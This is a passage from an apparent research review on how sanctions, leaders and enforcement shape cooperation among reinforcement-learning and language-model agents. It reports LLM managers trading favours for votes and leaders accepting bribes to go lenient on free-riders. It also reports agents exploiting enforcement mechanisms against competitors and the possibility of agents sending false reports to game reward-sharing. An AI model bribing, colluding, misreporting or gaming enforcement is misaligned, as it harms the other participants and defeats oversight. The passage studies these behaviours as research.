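When one agent cooperates and its partner defects, the first gives up reward and the partner keeps the gain. An agreement to share rewards prevents this only if it is enforced. Suppose two players each agree to keep 60% of their own reward and give the other 40% to their partner, and then the second player defects. If it hands over the agreed share, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 3, so the second gains nothing by defecting. Without that transfer, the first gets 0 and the second gets 5.

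In these experiments the software transfers the reward between agents, so they can't break an agreement. Outside the experiments, someone has to measure each agent's reward in a currency that all of them value equally, and collect it from agents that don't want to give it up. If a contract covers particular actions, someone must also observe those actions. Willis and colleagues suggest enforcing agreements through legal contracts, blockchain programs that pay automatically, or agents that can inspect one another's code. Where none of these is available, an agent has to protect itself by withdrawing cooperation from partners that exploit it, as agents trained with Advantage Alignment do.

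## Do sanctions work on agents built from language models?

Most of the agents discussed so far began with random behaviour and learned from reward. A language model starts with tendencies learned from human writing and from its developer's later training. Most studies don't train it further, but describe the game in a prompt, ask for a decision, and add the results to the next prompt. Piche and colleagues are an exception, because they trained language models in the games themselves. Without such training, a fine can't gradually change a model's policy as it would a reinforcement learner's, and can affect behaviour only through the information about it in the prompt.

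### Choosing whether to face punishment

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play fifteen rounds of a public goods game. At the start of each round, every agent joined one of two groups. It then received 20 tokens and could contribute any number to its group's fund, which multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally among the group's members.

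In the sanctioning group, members had another 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. Agents in the other group could only keep their second 20 tokens. The agents couldn't talk and got new labels every round, so they couldn't track a particular free-rider from one round to the next.

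A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while each token of punishment lowers the total by 4. Without punishment, average earnings would therefore be 40 plus 0.6 for every token contributed. The table compares that figure with what the agents actually earned per round:

| Model | Contribution (of 20) | Earnings before punishment losses | Actual earnings | Chose the sanctioning group |
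|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 100% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 48.9 | 41.4 | 59% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 48.6 | 45.7 | 98% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 98% |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 47.5 | 37.0 | 70% |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 46.6 | 41.5 | 100% |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 45.6 | 43.7 | 43% |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 45.5 | 43.5 | 48% |
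| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 43.2 | 39.8 | 28% |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the ordinary models, which never contributed 5 tokens or fewer, while o1-mini did so in 69% of its decisions.

The models that contributed the most did not earn the most. GPT-4o had the highest earnings, although it contributed 5 tokens fewer than Llama, because its agents hardly ever punished. At high effort, o3-mini earned less than the 40 tokens it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished, although this result comes from a single run. Every model rewarded more often than it punished. People did the opposite in the experiment that the game is based on, where they contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

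Each agent had to justify its decisions, and GPT-4o sorted the justifications into types. When o1-mini decided how much to contribute, 28% of its justifications appealed to free-riding and 36% to the Nash equilibrium, compared with 0.1% and 4% for the ordinary models. A typical justification was that nothing in the sanction-free group would make others contribute more, so contributing nothing maximised the agent's own payoff. When o1-mini chose a group, it often cited lower risk or simplicity. These stated reasons may not be what determined the model's choices.

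The experiment had no version without a sanctioning group, so it can't show whether sanctions raised contributions. Sanctions may have mattered little to the ordinary models. GPT-4o contributed nearly 14 tokens with almost no punishment. In one extra run, Llama contributed as much as before even though each token of punishment took away only 1 token.

Language models also left peer punishment out of rules they wrote for themselves. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) describes experiments in which six copies of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B proposed rules and voted on them. In one of the three games, a public goods game, players could pay to punish one another. In 30 runs, no group proposed a rule that members should punish one another this way, although one proposal was a 5% penalty for low contributions.

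An outside search program did find such a rule: contribute all 10 tokens and punish anyone who gives less. On a measure that combines contributions, survival and free-riding, groups under this rule scored best when the multiplier was 1.5 but worst when it was 0.75. At 0.75, the rule still made agents contribute, although they got back only 7.5 tokens for every 10 even if everyone obeyed.

### The same game with and without punishment

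Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, made the comparison that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left out. Teo used the ten-round public goods game from Herrmann and colleagues' study of 16 cities. The players were Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, measured in billions of parameters (B). The last column shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed:

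| Players | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 | – |
| **0.5B** | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.3 | 0.07 |
| **1.5B** | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.2 | 0.62 |
| **3B** | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.3 | −0.01 |
| **7B** | 15.6 | 13.6 | −2.0 | 0.54 |
| **14B** | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 | 0.41 |
| **32B** | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

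Punishment raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered the models' contributions at every size. Three of the models punished generous agents more than stingy ones, and only the largest clearly punished stingy agents more. Revenge doesn't explain the punishment of generous agents, since agents that were punished more in one round did not punish noticeably more in the next. Teo treats the pattern as tentative because it changed with model size and prompt wording.

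Teo also called the same sanction "punishment", "deduction", "fee" or "points", and no name consistently led to higher contributions. The 14B model's final contribution was 10.7 tokens under "punishment" and 5.9 under "points", but the 7B model's was highest under "fee" and lowest under "punishment". Teo concludes that the sanction's economic cost, not its name, lowered contributions.

A simpler explanation for why punishment failed to raise contributions is that the agents weren't told about it when they chose how much to contribute. In the prompts that Teo published, the one for this decision describes the fund, past contributions and the agent's own past earnings, but doesn't mention punishment. That appears only in a separate prompt after everyone has contributed. People who play this game know in advance that others may punish them, so the threat can deter them from contributing too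 little. The models could at most detect that they had earned less than expected, and they had to reply with only a number, so they had no room to work out why.

### A leader with the power to fine

One way around the second-order free-rider problem is to let a single agent do the punishing. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) let a manager in a group of five spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishing the others and up to 10 on rewarding them. Each token spent on punishment took away 3, and each token spent on reward added 3. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus over 20 rounds.

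Grok 3 cooperated in 16% of its decisions when its group had neither messages nor a manager, in 95% when the group could exchange messages, and in 100% when it also had a manager. Qwen Plus cooperated in 62% of its decisions with messages alone, and in 56% to 76% with a manager as well.

The cooperation rate also doesn't show how much agents contributed, because any contribution above zero counts as cooperation. Claude's rate was 100% both when it gave 10 tokens without messages and when it gave all 20 after public messages. Results varied between experiments too. With no manager and no messages, Gemini cooperated in 96% of its decisions in one experiment and 55.5% in another.

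Groups that mixed five of the six models provide a better test because they could exchange messages whether or not they had a manager. All six mixes cooperated in 99% to 100% of decisions when they had an elected manager. Without one, the mix that excluded Qwen cooperated in 99.5% of decisions, and the five that included it cooperated in 80.5% to 90%. A manager seems to help when a group contains a persistent free-rider, although each mix without a manager had only two runs.

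When the manager's job paid 5 tokens per round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began to offer private favours for votes, but GPT-4o still did not. Elections rarely removed a manager. Single-model groups kept theirs in all 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 44 of 48.

In this study, agents were slightly more honest when punishment was visible. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok kept all their promises about contributions when everyone could see whom the manager punished and why. When targets did not learn who had punished them, the three models broke between 2% and 4.3% of their promises. Qwen broke about 21% in both cases. The results varied so much between experiments that differences of a few points mean little.

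### When visible punishment backfires

Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, studied newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, in 4,320 games of 15 rounds. Each of five players received 10 points per round. Each point contributed returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every player, depending on the game. One player was the permanent leader and could fine the other four without spending its own points. Fined points left the game.

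In some games, members could also make private payments to the leader. In others, one member was scripted to never contribute and to offer the leader 1 point every round. The researchers ran each version with and without disclosure. With disclosure, everyone could see the past contributions, the offers to the leader, the leader's responses and the fines.

All players aimed to maximise their own earnings, but some leaders were also instructed to maximise the group's earnings, or to put the group's earnings first. The table gives the group's average earnings per round, first without disclosure and then with it. Without fines, a group would earn an average of 50 if nobody contributed and 125 if everyone contributed everything.

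| Model and leader's goal | Fines only | Payments allowed | Paying free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Luna, own earnings** | 92.5 → 98.4 | 84.7 → 78.5 | 72.2 → 61.2 |
| **Luna, group's earnings too** | 84.8 → 88.6 | 79.7 → 78.5 | 66.7 → 58.5 |
| **Luna, group's earnings first** | 97.2 → 98.3 | 91.8 → 90.0 | 74.7 → 72.1 |
| **Haiku, own earnings** | 83.3 → 81.8 | 73.7 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 58.0 |
| **Haiku, group's earnings too** | 75.1 → 74.1 | 72.4 → 73.0 | 60.2 → 56.5 |
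| **Haiku, group's earnings first** | 65.6 → 70.0 | 63.2 → 69.0 | 61.5 → 56.2 |

Disclosure did little harm when leaders could only fine. When members could pay the leader, disclosure made a statistically significant difference in two of the six cases, worsening the result in one and improving it in the other. With the paying free-rider, earnings fell in all six cases, and the drop was statistically significant in five.

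Luna's leaders were more lenient with members who offered them money. When payments were possible but not disclosed, leaders concerned only with their own earnings fined a free-rider 7.7 points on average if it offered nothing and 1.8 if it made an offer. A member gains between 3 and 7 points by keeping all 10 of its points, depending on the return on contributions, so only the larger fine cancels the gain. When the group included the paying free-rider, disclosure showed everyone that free-riding was profitable, and the members' average contribution under these leaders fell from 6.3 points to 3.1.

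Bribery can't explain the losses in the Haiku groups, where members hardly ever made offers. Baltaji and Varshney suggest that merely seeing someone contribute nothing led members to give less, even when the leader punished it. They disclosed contributions, offers and fines together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of each. Such an effect may also explain why visibility looked better in Seyedin and colleagues' study, where workers could see punishments but not one another's contributions.

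The group earned less when Haiku leaders were told to put it first. With fines only and no disclosure, the group earned 65.6 points instead of 83.3, and members contributed 2.1 points instead of 6.2. A fine lowers the group's earnings immediately and can raise contributions only later, so this instruction may make a leader too lenient.

The study had no groups without a leader, so it doesn't establish how much the fines achieved overall. Members did seem to respond to them. In the games with the paying free-rider, other Luna members who made an offer and were still fined raised their next contribution by an average of 0.7 to 5.6 points. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, since members who contribute little have more room to raise their contributions than to lower them.

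### Peer sanctions and top-down rules in a marketplace

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared peer sanctions with other ways of enforcing honest trade. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 each made one of three goods and traded by barter. An agent lost 1 point of utility for each unit it made and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. It could also take a partner's goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen told the agents in the prompt that they had no obligation to cooperate and should maximise their own utility. From round 51, Ng and Shen added 16 agents scripted to cheat, in three waves.

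The table gives the average utility that an honest agent accumulated:

| Mechanism | How it works | First 50 rounds | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mediation** | A neutral program carries out a trade if both sides hand it over | 359 | 1,556 |
| **Changing partners** | Agents can cut links to cheats and request new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
| **Top-down rules** | A program monitors trades, then warns, fines and suspends offenders | 318 | 1,288 |
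| **Messages only** | No enforcement | 318 | 1,209 |
| **Contracts** | Agents can sign deals with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| **Reputation** | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 283 | 1,105 |
| **Complaints** | A victim pays 1 to complain, and a guilty trader pays 5 | 206 | 852 |
| **Peer sanctions** | An agent pays 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

Peer sanctions came last, 43% below the market with no enforcement. The sanctions themselves, which destroy 4 units of utility for each unit spent, are a more likely cause than the second-order free-rider problem, which is Ng and Shen's explanation. Sanctions may also have lowered utility by discouraging trade. If agents had left punishment to others, they should have done about as well as those with messages only. Agents with peer sanctions were also already 41% behind in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats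 had arrived.

Under the top-down rules, no agent had to pay to punish, and an agent was at fault if it met fixed criteria, such as cheating in more than 40% of recent trades. These rules also produced the most equal earnings, with a Gini coefficient of 0.07 compared with 0.22 under mediation.

Each condition had only one run, so the 7% advantage of top-down rules over messages alone could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the result of peer sanctions, which trailed by a wide margin. In a later run with mediation, Ng and Shen replaced the scripted cheats with language models instructed to sabotage the market, and honest agents earned 14% more.

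Agents can also turn enforcement against their competitors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms for competitive advantage, although nobody had trained or prompted them to. Mechanisms designed with this risk in mind resisted exploitation in three simulated environments and penalised violations at a similar or lower cost. If traders in Ng and Shen's marketplace misused sanctions in the same way, that would help explain the losses before the cheats arrived.

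### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways that they don't directly contradict one another:

| Study | Rounds | Who can punish | Goal in the prompt | Same game without punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues** | 15 | Members of the group with sanctions | None | No |
| **Teo** | 10 | Every player | None | Yes |
| **Seyedin and colleagues** | 20 | One manager | Own earnings | Yes, for mixed groups |
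| **Baltaji and Varshney** | 15 | One leader | Own earnings | No |
| **Ng and Shen** | 200 | Every trader, or a program | Own utility | Yes |

Being able to avoid punishment probably matters a great deal. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, o1-mini could free-ride without being punished by joining the group without sanctions, and it did so 72% of the time. Luna and Haiku are also reasoning models and were explicitly told to maximise their own earnings, but they had no other group to join. Under leaders with the same goal, and without payments or disclosure, Luna members contributed 7.5 of their 10 points and Haiku members 6.2. They also lost less by contributing, since each point returned at least 0.3 to the giver, compared with 0.23 per token if all seven of the earlier agents joined the same group. The free-riding of the older reasoning models may therefore be due as much to the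 game as to their reasoning.

Prompts also matter. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described their game as a community project, o1-mini's rate of free-riding fell from 69% to 46% in a single run. The number of rounds explains the results less well. Punishment left people better off only in longer games. Traders in the marketplace, however, earned less from peer sanctions in the last 50 rounds than in the first 50, although nearly half of them were cheats by then.

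The two studies that compare a game with peer punishment to the same game without it use Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, both first released in 2024. Baltaji and Varshney tested much newer models, but only with a leader who imposes the fines. None of these experiments includes GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.1, the models whose generosity towards other models Perrault and Wilder measured.

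## Does learned cooperation hold with new partners, larger groups and changed rewards?

Agents that cooperate in one experiment may stop when their partners, group size or rewards change. Most experiments test agents in self-play, with copies of themselves or the partners they trained with. Success in these tests is weak evidence that agents will cooperate with new partners, because agents that train together can come to rely on conventions that outsiders don't know.

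Suppose two agents in Clean Up learn that whoever starts on the left cleans the river, while a second pair learns that whoever starts on the right does. Both pairs coordinate perfectly. But if an agent from one pair plays with an agent from the other, either both clean or neither does, depending on where they start.

### Testing agents among strangers

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test of how well trained agents perform with unfamiliar ones. Researchers can train their agents in a game for as long as they like. The test then puts some of these agents into the same game with unfamiliar agents that the test's designers trained to behave in particular ways, such as cleaning only when others clean. The tested agents can't learn during the test, and their score is their own average return,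 excluding what the unfamiliar agents earn.

The tested agents outnumber the strangers in "resident" scenarios and are outnumbered by them in "visitor" scenarios. A third type fills the game with copies of a single tested agent, to show what would happen if everyone behaved like it. The first version of the suite had 21 games and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) expanded it to over 50 games and 250 scenarios.

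Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms, using either individual reward or a shared reward equal to the group's average. In a Stag Hunt, two of the algorithms did about as well in self-play with either reward, but the agents trained on the shared reward did much worse among strangers. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. Training against varied partners, as Weis and colleagues did, is one way to avoid this. In Clean Up, however, only agents trained on the shared reward did significantly better than random.

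Which training method ranks higher depends on whose returns are counted. Agents trained on individual reward scored higher overall, but unfamiliar agents usually earned more when they played with agents trained on the shared reward.

### How a free-rider can score well

The five-player public goods game from earlier, with a multiplier of 3, shows the problem. Suppose that strangers always contribute. The table compares three policies for the tested agents:

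| | Always contributes | Always free-rides | Contributes only if its own kind are the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One tested agent, four strangers: score** | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| **One tested agent, four strangers: strangers' average** | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| **Four tested agents, one stranger: score** | 3.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| **Five copies of one tested agent: score** | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

An agent that always free-rides scores well as a visitor but badly among its own kind, so testing it in all three types of scenario reveals its weakness. An agent that can recognise its own kind avoids this problem and gets the best score in every scenario, although it exploits strangers whenever they are the majority.

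### What won the contest

Entrants to a 2023 contest built agents whose learned cooperation held in new scenarios. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final, which used four games and 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Eight teams beat the best earlier result.

The winning agents followed rules that their designers had written separately for each game, which the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes, and had not learned any of their behavior. In a game about claiming territory, the agents fired a beam as a greeting when they met, treated anyone who didn't do the same as a stranger, and attacked strangers within reach. In Clean Up, they lined up along a wall, and the two nearest the river went to clean it. These two switched to picking apples once they saw enough other players in the water.

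The appendix also describes a scenario in which strangers cleaned the river if they saw a tested agent cleaning it. The tested agents used a line-up to recognise one another, got the strangers to start cleaning, and then only ate apples.

Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the strangers with low returns, especially if those teams used hand-written rules. The top two teams also did very badly in some games. In hindsight, the organisers would have ranked teams game by game and used several measures of welfare.

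*Beyond the high score*, a later analysis by Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), supports this criticism. They labelled each scenario by the cooperative abilities it required. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required none, and some lower-ranked entries were better at cooperating.

### The contest for language models

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 successor in which agents interacted through text. All 25 teams had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so they competed on the code they wrote around it. Their agents haggled over fruit, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, chose a pub with friends and played social dilemmas on a reality show. The final used new settings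 and unfamiliar partners.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five entries did clearly better than a simple "rational" agent that the organisers used for comparison. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed from the rational agent most in their skill at persuasion, while the weakest entries were particularly bad at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

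Several teams reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so they may have tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios. The model also sometimes failed to produce relevant text. The contest used only one small model from 2024, so it provides little evidence about what newer models can do.

### Larger groups

The number of agents that follow a policy can matter as much as who their partners are. Trivedi and colleagues point out that one agent taking too much from a shared resource may do no harm, but many doing so can destroy it.

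*Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, by Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, reports the largest test of learned punishment. Groups of 32, 64 and 128 independent Q-learners played 4,000 rounds of a public goods game with a multiplier of 2. In each round the agents also met in random pairs, and each could choose to penalise either contributing or free-riding. If an agent's partner had done what the agent penalised, a fine was moved from the partner's reward to the agent's. Punishing therefore didn't reduce the punisher's reward, and fines left the group's total reward unchanged.

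With fines, more than 90% of agents contributed at every group size. Without them, cooperation was low and unstable. But Schmid and colleagues also raised the maximum fine as groups grew, from 70 for 32 agents to 160 for 64 and 300 for 128, so the experiment doesn't show that a fine of fixed size works in groups of any size. By the published formula, a free-rider gains less than 1 per round and 32 contributors earn a total of 32. The graph for 32 agents has a scale that runs to 1,000, which suggests that the experiment multiplied all payoffs by the number of agents. If so, a free-rider would gain 30, 62 and 126 per round in the three groups, and the maximum fine would be about two and a half times the gain in each.

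This result also doesn't show that cooperation would last. By the end of training, about 60 of the 64 agents in the middle group contributed, so agents that penalised free-riding rarely collected a fine. An agent that penalised contributing collected 160 from almost every partner. About 14 agents did this, and the other 50 could have earned more by doing the same. In the two-player version, Schmid and colleagues found no stable equilibrium, and they suggest that cooperation lasted because the agents gradually stopped exploring.

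Later tests have used smaller groups. Dasgupta and Musolesi's populations of up to 30 agents behaved much like their groups of five, but they too had a bounty that made punishing profitable. Large groups can also fail because of the learning algorithm rather than the incentives. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a set of 20 test environments, Pant and Yu (2026) found that training broke down early for some algorithms with many agents.

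### When the rewards change scale

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a fine of 2.5 is enough to deter defection. If every payoff becomes ten times larger, the dilemma is the same but the fine no longer deters defection, because exploiting a cooperator yields 47.5 after the fine and cooperating yields only 30.

If payoffs shrink to a tenth of their original size, the fine still deters defection, but one mistaken fine destroys as much as two players gain from six rounds of cooperation.

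Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, show that payments have the same weakness. In an earlier method called MATE, agents acknowledge each other's cooperation with payments of a fixed size $x$. In the prisoner's dilemma this makes cooperation the best choice if

$$x \geq \max\left(P - S,\ \frac{T-R}{3}\right),$$

which is 1 for the payoffs above and 10 if they are all multiplied by ten. Rewards can change in this way when a designer moves agents from a simulation to the real world, when sensors wear out or when demand shifts.

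Their own method, DRIVE, replaces the fixed payment with the difference between the agents' rewards:

1. An agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average and sends back the result.
3. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest result it calculated from its own.

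If one player keeps exploiting the other, it sends 5 and gets back $0 - 5 = -5$. It ends up with 0 and its partner with 5, so they have swapped payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 5 |
| **Defect** | 0 | 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, even if every payoff is multiplied by ten. In larger groups the gains and losses don't balance, since two exploited neighbours would each gain 5 while the defector loses only 5. The adjusted rewards are therefore pseudorewards and shouldn't count as welfare.

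Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the prisoner's dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. With constant rewards, it cooperated about as well as MATE. They then changed the rewards during training in four ways: a steady rise to five times their size, a decline to under 2%, a jump to ten times followed by further steps, and swings that sometimes came close to zero. DRIVE agents kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when the swings made the rewards almost vanish. MATE got worse in every case except Harvest with steadily rising rewards, and sometimes did worse than ordinary independent learning. LIO, whose agents learn how much to pay one another, held up only in four-agent Coins. (These comparisons measure cooperation, such as the share of coins that agents took in their own colour, not total reward.)

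These tests changed all agents' rewards by the same factor. If only one agent's rewards grew tenfold, its neighbours would respond to its honest earnings as if it had exploited them. DRIVE also depends on truthful replies, which self-interested agents have no reason to give. If two agents cooperate and earn 3 each, but one falsely reports an average of 0, its own reward rises to 6 and its partner's falls to 0. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation.

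### Does restarting the world prevent institutions?

Most experiments with learning agents reset the world after each episode, so depleted resources, such as apples, return and bad reputations disappear. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue in *Same Method, Different Task* that this removes the pressure that gives rise to social structure. An agent has reason to protect its reputation or a shared resource only if it will need them later.

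Game theory partly supports the argument, because threats deter less as a known last round approaches. A punisher that fines a free-rider ten steps before the end can benefit from at most ten steps of better behaviour in that episode.

The experiment by Downes and colleagues provides much weaker support. Groups of four language-model agents drew supplies from a common store for eight periods. In one version the supplies had no later effect, and in the other each agent had to keep a reserve above zero or leave the game for good. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its withdrawals in the last period by 17.7 units in the first version and by 6.0 in the second. But agents always received what they asked for and couldn't affect one another's survival, so, as Downes and colleagues acknowledge, the game contained no social dilemma. Both versions also ended after eight periods, so the experiment didn't compare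 a world that restarts with one that continues.

Köster and colleagues' agents learned to punish taboo-breakers even though their world restarted every 1,000 steps, because a restart doesn't erase what agents have learned. It does erase the events of the episode, so agents usually can't hold one another to account for what happened earlier. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents in Escape Room a record of who had gained in earlier episodes, the agents began to share the work of pulling the lever, but their total reward fell sharply.

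Institutions may not last even in a continuing world. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations, the duty to clean the river died out as newcomers replaced older agents. Agents can also forget a norm that works, which is one reason Vinitsky and colleagues had to freeze their agents' classifiers.

Restarts also let agents learn from disasters. The agents in Perolat and colleagues' Harvest experiment recovered from overharvesting only because each new episode restored all the apples; otherwise, the first collapse would have been permanent. Researchers could separate these effects by restoring the apples after each episode while letting agents keep their identities and a record of what each had done.
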